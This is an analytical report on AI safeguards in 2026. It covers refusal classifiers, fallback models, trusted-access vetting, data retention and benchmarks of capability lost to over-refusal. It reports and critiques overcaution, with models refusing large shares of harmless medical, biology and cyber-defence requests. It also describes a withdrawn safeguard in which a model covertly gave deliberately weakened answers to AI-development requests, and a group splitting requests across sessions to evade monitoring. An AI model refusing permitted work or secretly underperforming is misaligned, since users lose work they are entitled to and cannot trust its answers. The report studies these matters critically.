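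Anthropic made the first large correction in early August. It rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Patients could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, and students could ask about cells. Most dual-use requests still triggered a fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development.

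The 85% figure covers all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistaken. A provider could achieve it with a more accurate classifier or a narrower safety margin, and only the first avoids a tradeoff with safety. Anthropic describes doing some of both. It also checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research requests, but that doesn't show that it misses no more of them than the old one.

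Changes to cybersecurity safeguards followed on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the model partly as a response to customers' feedback on safeguards. Anthropic estimated that users of the coding tool Claude Code would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the new pattern for releases, with a more intelligent model no longer enough unless it comes with updates that address customers' concerns.

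Much of the change concerned finding vulnerabilities in software. Fable 5.1 may look for them in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but still not in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Anthropic expects this distinction to favour defenders, who usually have the source code of their own software, whereas attackers often have only the binary. The restriction will sometimes hinder defenders, for instance when a hospital wants to check a medical device whose maker won't share the code.

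Fable 5.1 was also better at hacking than Fable 5, and Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for that reason. Even so, Anthropic expected significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but more than on Opus 5. The biology safeguards did not change.

After Anthropic loosened its screening, Kelly warned in *Claude Fable 5.1* that companies were now responsible for the checks it had dropped. Kelly was writing for Waxell, whose blog promotes controls on AI agents while they run, so the warning also serves Waxell's commercial interests. But companies that had relied on Anthropic's classifier to stop their coding agents from probing for vulnerabilities did lose that protection in September.

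Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the same division on 9 November, with a safeguarded Fable for everyone and a less restricted Mythos for organisations that pass one of its verification programmes. On its help page, Anthropic lists the same blocked subjects for all three versions of Fable, tells people doing even routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, and advises professional biologists not to rely on the models at all. Five months of refinement had helped patients and students a great deal, programmers somewhat, and virologists without verified access very little.

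### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard. When it detected a request about developing leading AI models, such as building the systems that train them, it gave a deliberately weakened answer instead of refusing or falling back. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, calling the intervention "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it was meant to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break the company's terms.

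Goldman collected reactions to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said that losing access to leading models for his work in such an underhand way was appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

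Anthropic backed down on 10 June, one day after the launch. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic then revised the system card to describe a safeguard that, like the others, triggers a fallback to an Opus model. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

A serious argument for secrecy is that every visible block shows an attacker where the boundary lies. In one of Anthropic's robustness tests, an automated attacker finds out each time a classifier stops it, then goes back a few steps and tries something else. It would not get that information if the model silently gave a weaker answer instead.

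Hidden safeguards, however, harm honest users more than refusals do. At a rate of 0.03%, they would affect 300 of every million requests, and none of the users who sent them would have known that anything was wrong. A researcher who gets a refusal can try another model or ask for an exemption, but one who gets a bad answer that looks good may build on it for weeks. She also can't report a mistake she hasn't noticed, so Anthropic loses some of the reports it says it uses to narrow its safeguards. Even users the safeguard never affects now have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

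Providers can make probing expensive without hiding anything from users. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including some about biology and AI development. This is fairer than secretly weakening the answer, because the user knows what happened, but a biology student can still pay for a harmless request blocked by mistake. Anthropic limits the charge to the subjects where it says its false-positive rates are lowest.

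### How OpenAI and Google do it

OpenAI's safeguards have much the same structure. Its system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes two levels of automated checks on biology, in addition to safe-completions. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the content with a list of threats and determines whether to block it. OpenAI can also ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, which addresses the problem of retries. It has used fallbacks too. According to its documentation for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, requests that its systems flagged as a cyber risk could be sent to the older GPT-5.2.

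In practice, OpenAI's safeguards differ from Anthropic's more in scope than in technique. In the BioTIER tests, most GPT-5-generation models refused both dangerous and harmless questions less often than the larger Claude models did.

Google lets developers who build on its models decide part of what gets blocked. Its documentation for the Gemini programming interface describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. A developer can set each filter to block at a low, medium or high probability of harm, or not at all, so a writing tool for crime novelists can have different thresholds from a homework app. Developers cannot turn off protections against the worst material, such as content that endangers children. When a filter blocks an answer, the developer's software receives a code indicating this, and the developer can choose whether to tell the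 user.

Google notes that the adjustable filters block content based on how likely it is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. A threshold should account for both. Likelihood alone works tolerably for insults, where one miss does about as much harm as another, but a request with a 1% chance of being harmful should be treated differently if the harm is an epidemic. A setting that suits a homework app therefore can't also serve as the safeguard against biological weapons. Google appears to handle biology separately, with the outside filter that made Gemini 3.1 Pro stricter when the BioTIER researchers repeated their tests in July.

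## Giving verified professionals wider access

Through trusted access, a provider learns who a user is, where they work and what they plan to do, which is information a classifier lacks. The provider can therefore set a wide safety margin for the public without applying the same margin to virologists and security testers.

### How vetting changes the odds

Vetting is useful to the extent that it turns away malicious applicants more often than legitimate ones:

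odds of malice after vetting = odds before vetting × (share of malicious applicants accepted ÷ share of legitimate applicants accepted)

As an invented example, suppose one applicant in 10,000 intends harm, and the checks approve 90% of legitimate applicants but only 1% of malicious ones. About one in 900,000 approved applicants would then intend harm, a 90-fold reduction. At that rate, a provider can reasonably answer requests that it blocks for the public. Refusing a working virologist also does more harm than refusing a curious member of the public, which is another reason to answer. However, someone with a laboratory could do far more damage with a dangerous answer than someone without one.

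The result depends heavily on the 1%. A poisoner with a forged diploma may well fail a careful check, but a trained scientist with a post at a real institute and a harmful project would pass about as often as his colleagues. The fraction is then close to one, so vetting barely changes the odds, although the provider does know who he is.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated on 6 October 2026, describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a software flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems.

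A software company whose in-house testers want Red Team Access would go through these steps:

1. *Identity.* An administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, with its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying also needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
2. *Purpose and competence.* The company describes its security work and how it will use Claude. It confirms that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It also has to document its security programme, for example with a current certificate, and its team's skills, for example with a redacted test report.
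3. *Security controls.* The company attests that it uses phishing-resistant logins, runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and replaces its API keys (the passwords that let software use the model) at least every seven days.
4. *Activation.* After approval, an administrator assigns access to members of the named team, up to a limit of 75 people. If the company exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within it.
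5. *Monitoring.* Anthropic normally keeps a record of prompts and answers so that it can look for misuse.
6. *Withdrawal.* Anthropic can narrow or end the access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The security controls are needed because keys can be stolen. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes criminals who stole a victim's AI keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key that expired after seven days would have cut that short. If the stolen key had belonged to an approved red team, the criminals would also have faced weaker safeguards.

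OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows which safeguards a programme can lift at different levels of access. OpenAI asked its models to write a working exploit for a published flaw in a common web tool. For users with ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a verified defender, it provided the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but wouldn't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users, built a tool for attacking the live site and reported testing it by breaking into the vulnerable server. GPT-5.5-Cyber is hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, since OpenAI mainly trained it to be more permissive. A web address doesn't prove that the user may attack the site, so OpenAI has to rely on its vetting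 and its controls on the account.

Some safeguards stay in place for everyone. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from using its models to steal credentials or break into other people's systems. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier. Its cyber programme also leaves the biology safeguards unchanged, so verifying a drug company's security team doesn't give the company's chemists wider access to biology capabilities.

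### The programmes as of December 2026

Anthropic runs three programmes. Project Glasswing gives a selected group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the project has expanded to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists to the newer Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government.

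OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also has several levels. Botcrawl, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI aimed to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. By November, OpenAI had a newer cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, based partly on their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI also offers vetted customers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research.

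| Programme | Who can take part | What it opens | Published reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos-class models for securing important software | About 150 organisations in over fifteen countries, in one expansion |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier only | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with relaxed cyber safeguards | Up to 75 users per organisation in the middle tier and 25 in the top one |
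| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-science professionals | Mythos models with safeguards designed for professional research | US organisations only in September |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified defenders, as individuals or organisations | Fewer refusals; more permissive models at the highest level | A target of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Selected institutions |

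The US government is involved in all three of Anthropic's programmes. It collaborated on the release of Mythos 5 through Glasswing, helped to develop the life sciences programme, and takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. This helps Anthropic judge whether an organisation really has permission to attack a power grid, which it does badly on its own. It also makes access depend on US policy. According to DIGIT, the export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 3 July, HLTH (2026) reported that access was returning, but Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved. A European hospital that builds its defences around such a model has to plan for losing it at short notice.

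### Who is left out

Independent security researchers, including bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws for rewards) and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a paid subscription. The October rules list no nationality requirement, though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country. Individuals cannot move up to Red Team Access, regardless of skill.

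Small companies have more difficulty qualifying. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without one of these, it must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. A competent firm founded this spring would therefore not qualify by this route. Approved firms need separate permission to work for customers. Those customers may receive reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not prompt the model themselves.

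The gap is wider in biology. In August, Anthropic announced a discounted plan for scientists and project grants of up to $50,000 in credits, but biologists and chemists still had to use its Opus models. Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) describes a similar limit for researchers and young biotechnology companies working on rare diseases, who could spend their credits on Opus or other generally available models approved for biology, but not on Mythos. Such researchers may be missing a lot without access to Mythos. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 drug-relevant targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

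A university spin-off without an OpenAI service agreement falls outside OpenAI's biology programme too. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. Anthropic's discounted plan requires a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, who can then add students and the rest of the group. A student with a good idea but no supervisor in the field has nobody to add her. The security programmes ask applicants to describe work that a beginner may not yet do.

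Even qualified scientists can be denied access because they work outside the United States. In September, only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to give international partners access as quickly as possible.

A provider can also give people who don't qualify for wider access some of the model's benefits through a product with a narrow use. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on Mythos 5.2, scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Because such a tool is limited to this task, it matters less who uses it, and a small charity could fix its website without proving that it employs certified testers. Few tasks in biology could be packaged this way, although designing proteins for a list of approved drug targets might be one.

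### Waiting times and refusals

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team decisions currently take longer because of high demand. It has no target for Specialized Access. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets it while Anthropic considers the rest of the application. Two days is a long wait for a hospital whose records criminals are encrypting, so a security team needs to apply before it has an emergency.

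There is little evidence from applicants. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. This happened in the programme's early months, when it had a single level of access, and someone whose application had stalled would have had less reason to write a favourable account.

Anthropic's programme page gives no figures for how many people it has accepted or refused. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, but the page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Without refusal rates broken down by country and type of organisation, outsiders can't tell whether the checks accept 90% of legitimate applicants or 40%. They also can't tell whether a rejected laboratory was unsafe or merely lacked the right certificate. Anthropic warns that even accepted users will meet some refusals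 for permitted work.

### When the user really is a scientist

People who argue for vetting assume that genuine professionals are safe users. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report casts doubt on this. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, reviews the report's five biology cases, all of which involved scientists. Three concerned viruses: the application for research on making chikungunya more transmissible, a project to adapt H5N1 bird flu to spread between people, and an application to alter orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to help them evade the immune system.

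The two remaining cases concerned toxins. One scientist, who had state funding, compiled an atlas of toxins from venomous animals and built a system for improving them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but some of these molecules paralyse people. Another scientist redesigned lethal toxins, including some from bacteria, and wanted Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague.

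Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate and shut it down. The scientists were using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos, so none of these cases was a failure of trusted access. At least one scientist worked in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so a programme limited to US organisations would have turned that person away. That rejection would have been based on the country, though, and wouldn't have shown what the person intended.

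Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether or how the work was related to a weapons programme. He pointed out that all the pathogens are current public health threats somewhere in the world, and that the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. To judge a case, he would want the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme, but a company registration number and a selfie provide almost none of this.

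Some of the scientists hid their location or used dummy accounts and intermediaries, but this evasion is also ambiguous. People working on a weapons programme would want such secrecy, but so would an ambitious researcher who wants the tools her American competitors have. An unnamed biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the country limits cause some of the behaviour that looks suspicious.

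Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but an unspecified number had notable potential for other uses. Because Anthropic looked only at institutions it already distrusted, the figure doesn't measure how often scientists in general misuse a model. The findings do suggest that refusing everyone at such institutions would mostly stop harmless work.

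Identity checks still catch some people, because they are good at exposing lies about who someone is. In one of the report's weapons cases, a user in China who was working on an anti-torpedo system claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. A request for registration documents would have tested that claim. Identity checks are poor, however, at exposing people who lie, or are mistaken, about what their work is for. A provider could catch more of these cases by approving projects instead of people, with an institution's biosafety committee vouching for the experiments. This would work at an honest university but not at a weapons institute, where the committee would be part of the programme.

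### Monitoring and the loss of privacy

If vetting can't establish intent, the provider has to keep checking what accepted users do. A single request often isn't enough to judge a user's intent. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Detecting that purpose would have required comparing the sessions.

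For this reason Anthropic by default keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos models for 30 days. The users who need these models most often also have the most to lose from a stored copy. A bank's security team may paste in details of a flaw it hasn't repaired yet, and a drug company may paste in a molecule it hasn't patented. A leak from the provider's records would expose both. Many organisations had already negotiated *zero data retention*, under which Anthropic stores nothing. These organisations were not eligible for an earlier version of the cyber programme, described on Anthropic's application form *Cyber Use Case*, so they had to choose between confidentiality and access.

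Customers objected to data retention, which Anthropic lists alongside price and safeguards as a subject of their feedback. Anthropic says it developed its answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers in fields including healthcare, law and finance. Under this system, the prompts and answers stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring checks them there, and by default the customer's own staff review anything it flags for human attention.

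This should work well against an outsider with a stolen key or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them as much as Anthropic does. It offers much less protection if the customer itself is misusing the model. If an institute had a secret weapons project, its managers would be reviewing the alerts that their own project triggered. For customers in sensitive biology, a provider may therefore need to keep some right to review flagged conversations itself, or give that right to an independent body, although this would reduce the privacy the system offers.

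Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and its page for Mythos 5.2, released in November, still described it as unavailable. In the meantime, eligible members of the cyber programme who already had zero data retention can keep it, even with Mythos 5.2. The exemption protects their confidentiality, but it also means Anthropic has no stored records to check for some users with relaxed safeguards on its strongest cyber model.

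## Measuring how much useful capability is lost

Trusted access helps only the professionals whom a provider accepts. Everyone else still works under the public safeguards, and the provider can't judge whether those are justified until it measures how much useful capability they remove. It can count how many harmless requests the model refuses, score the model on whole tasks, compare the same model with and without safeguards, or compare a model before and after safety training.

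The measured loss of capability depends greatly on the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes tests of Claude Fable 5 by the testing company Vals AI in June 2026. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting a weaker model answer, Fable 5's score fell by 0.22 points on the company's overall index and by almost 38 points on a test of graduate-level science.

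### Counting wrongly refused requests

The most direct measure is the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

If a model refuses 12 of 100 ordinary questions about cells, its rate is 12%. A model can get a perfect rate by refusing nothing, so testers also send harmful requests and count how many of those it refuses. Youden's J, a statistic that originally served to rate diagnostic tests in medicine, combines the two results:

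J = share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered − 1

A model that makes no mistakes scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that answers everything, because neither distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

The overall refusal rate does not show this difference. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and refuse half of them. One refuses 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, for a J of 0.8. The other refuses 50 of each, for a J of 0.

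Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found in *RefusalBench* that ranking real models by refusal rate gives the wrong order too. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, a common task in drug research. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the target changes. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a staphylococcal toxin that US regulations control. If a model helps with the human protein but refuses the toxin, the type of task can't be the reason for the refusal.

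A May 2026 test ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at detecting the dual-use prompts, so its users lost answers without any benefit to the public that the test could detect.

A filter on Anthropic's service probably caused the Anthropic models' refusals. Of these refusals, 99.8% carried the same policy code, and changing the standing instructions moved the models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points. The same changes moved the rates of three other companies' models by between 27 and 87 points, so the false-positive rates of those three companies' models depend partly on the instructions the tester chose.

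One weakness of J is that it depends on the labels, which are debatable for dual-use work. For example, a scientist could have a good reason to ask for a protein that binds to a staphylococcal toxin, since it might neutralise the toxin in a patient or detect it in food. Yet a model that refuses her request will tend to get a higher J.

J also gives equal weight to both kinds of error. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that a model misses and *f* its false-positive rate, so that J = 1 − *m* − *f*. If *p* is again the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the damage from answering one, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one, the expected cost per request is:

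*p* · *H* · *m* + (1 − *p*) · *C* · *f*

J ranks models by this cost only if *pH* equals (1 − *p*)*C*. Suppose one model catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones, while another catches 96% and wrongly refuses 24%. (These are close to the BioTIER results for Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.) The first has a slightly higher J (0.75 against 0.72), but the second is the better choice once *pH* is about 20% larger than (1 − *p*)*C*. That is plausible for biological weapons but unlikely for rude jokes. Testers should therefore publish both error rates, so that readers can apply their own weights.

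A yes-or-no count also doesn't capture partial help. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models answered dual-use prompts with a mix of warnings and help. To a researcher, such an answer could be nearly as useful as a full one or nearly useless.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

Prompts that researchers write for a test may not resemble what people actually ask. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The competition authorises everything the students do, so every refusal is a false positive.

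The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Campbell and colleagues counted evasive replies and generic advice as refusals, so their rates are higher than if they had counted only flat refusals.

The refusals fell mostly on the work that matters most during an attack:

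| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against intruders | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

A security team that saw only the average of 12.2% would have little idea that it might lose more than 40% of answers when securing a server.

Requests with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that vocabulary, not intent, drives refusals is too strong, because this comparison, unlike the matched sets in RefusalBench, does not hold the task constant. A student who writes "exploit" may also be asking for something riskier than one who doesn't. The three published percentages also imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words, and that these requests account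 for roughly one refusal in eight. Attack words and statements of authorisation alone predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning predicted them well.

The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned that they had permission, compared with 11.6% for the others. The researchers tested the effect of these statements by removing them and asking again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. They refused 50% of requests that contained both attack words and a claim of authorisation, but that figure seems to be based on only about ten conversations.

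A provider that wants to take permission into account should therefore record it in the user's account, as trusted access programmes do, rather than rely on a claim in the prompt.

### Lost performance on whole tasks

Refusal counts treat every refusal as equally costly. In practice, one refusal can ruin a long piece of work. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step can end the whole run. If a model refused 5% of steps at random, it would finish a ten-step task only 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Testers can capture such losses by scoring the finished task. For an exam, they can calculate two scores:

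score with refusals counted as wrong = correct answers ÷ all questions

score on answered questions = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, did this for eight medical tests in July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards in August. They scored the answers against fixed keys and ran the same questions on Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. Fable 5 refused at least 8% of the questions on each of six tests. It refused none on the other two, which were both about X-rays and other medical scans. The last column of the table estimates what Fable 5 would have scored if Opus 4.8 had answered the refused questions.

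| Test | Refused | Score, refusals wrong | Score on answered questions | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 with fallback (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% | 64.3% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 8.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 62.3% | 78.7% |
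| PathVQA (tissue images) | 41.5% | 17.0% | 29.3% | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| RareBench (rare diseases, first guess correct) | 99.4% | 0.4% | Only six scorable answers | 27.4% | 27.6% |

Okonkwo and colleagues argue that Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, knew at least as much medicine as its predecessors and first scored lower on MedQA because it was refusing to answer questions. Their evidence is good. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused, so the questions were not unusually hard.

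The score on answered questions may not represent the whole benchmark, though, because Fable 5's safeguards determined which questions were counted. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from Step 1, the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. The 96.6% score is therefore for an exam with much of the basic science removed. Fable 5 might have done better or worse on the missing questions, and finding out requires access to the unrestricted model.

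The most extreme case is RareBench, which gives a model a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while the other three models refused none. Okonkwo and colleagues then removed an opening line from the prompt that cast the model as a tool for specialist doctors, but Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115. It named the right disease first in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered. That is higher than any other model's score on the full test, but the 104 cases were a selected sample.

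Refusal rates varied with the type of disease. In the reworded run, Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by severe metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, which many countries test newborns for. It refused 48.8% of cases from another collection, in which the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these rates to the original prompt, but the case counts add up to 1,115, the total for the reworded run. The safeguards were also inconsistent within a single disease. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

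Okonkwo and colleagues could not reconcile these refusals with the example in Anthropic's documentation, which concerned the design of virus shells. The broad block at launch plausibly explains much of the pattern, but not why the results were so much worse for childhood metabolic diseases than for autoimmune ones. Repeating the eight tests would be an easy way to check how much the August changes helped.

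### What a fallback recovers

If a provider passes refused questions to another model, the user loses only the difference between the two. Let *r* be the share of questions refused, *A* the main model's score on those it answers, and *B* the fallback model's score on those it receives:

score with fallback = (1 − *r*) × *A* + *r* × *B*

On MedQA, Fable 5 answered 82.6% of the questions and got 96.6% of those right. If Opus 4.8 does as well on the refused questions as on the exam as a whole, it gets 95.0% of the other 17.4% right:

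0.826 × 96.6% + 0.174 × 95.0% ≈ 96.3%

If the provider simply blocks those questions, the score is 79.7%.

The assumption about Opus 4.8 could be wrong, since most of the refused questions were basic science, but the published counts limit the possible error. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. Opus 4.8 answered at least 215 of those 258 correctly. Even if the 215 included all 36 that Fable 5 got wrong, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 179 of the refused questions correctly. The score with fallback would therefore be at least 93.8%, and at most 97.2% if Opus 4.8 got every refused question right.

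This is a strong argument for fallbacks, but MedQA understates how much capability they lose. All four models score about 95% on it, so swapping one for another changes little. On the image questions in MedXpertQA, Fable 5 scored about 18 points higher than Opus 4.8, and a doctor who triggers a fallback with a question like these loses most of the benefit of using the newer model. A provider that wants to know how much capability its fallback loses should test it on questions that the weaker model often gets wrong.

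The fallback did not run in the biomedical study. Okonkwo and colleagues used Anthropic's programming interface, and all 1,945 refusals listed Fable 5 as the model and contained no usable answer. They probably hadn't enabled the optional fallback. Users of software without the fallback would have got the 79.7% result, while users of the Claude app would have got something close to the 96.3% result.

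Vals AI's two sets of scores show the same effect on other tests. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the overall index with the fallback and 74.92% without it, a small difference because few of the questions triggered a safeguard. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it scored 93.18% with the fallback, the second-best result of any model, and 55.56% without it, which ranked 94th.

Fallbacks look worse on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended projects, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the pass rate was only 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks were probably not much harder, since GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% of all tasks.

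### One model with two sets of safeguards

Comparing different models always leaves some doubt about whether a gap comes from the safeguards or from the models themselves. A provider can remove that doubt by testing one model twice:

capability loss = score with relaxed safeguards − score with full safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 make this possible because they are the same model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a loss of 5.1 points, or about 8% of Mythos 5.1's score.

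Anthropic ran 660 trials of Mythos 5.1 and 990 of Fable 5.1, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The gap between their scores is about twice its standard error, so the true loss could be anything from almost zero to about ten points. Since both versions attempted the same tasks, publishing the results task by task would give a more precise estimate and show which kinds of work the safeguards interrupted.

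The Terminal-Bench section of the system card gives the two scores without explaining the difference. A footnote on the launch page, quoted by the software blogger paddo in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), attributes the gap to tasks "on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic expects the safeguards it released with the model to narrow the gap. The 55.8% may therefore be slightly too low for the released product, although Anthropic would have to repeat the test to confirm this.

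Most of the interventions were probably mistakes. Anthropic describes the tasks as emphasizing computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance, and little of that work resembles an attack on a computer. Paddo argues that the tasks contain no cybersecurity, so the entire loss comes from false positives. Anthropic's description only partly supports this, because it lists areas of emphasis and a few tasks could still touch on security.

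The earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored 42% and 45% on the same test. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, notes in a report on Anthropic's June system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials in the card's Terminal-Bench run fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, yet Fable 5's scores stayed close to those of Mythos 5. A safeguard can therefore intervene often with little loss of capability, as long as the weaker model can finish the task.

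The measured loss also depends on how the tester scores an intervention. On OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 zero for any task in which a safeguard intervened. On most other tests, it let an Opus model finish the task. Two losses in the same results table can therefore apply to different products, one with a fallback model and one without.

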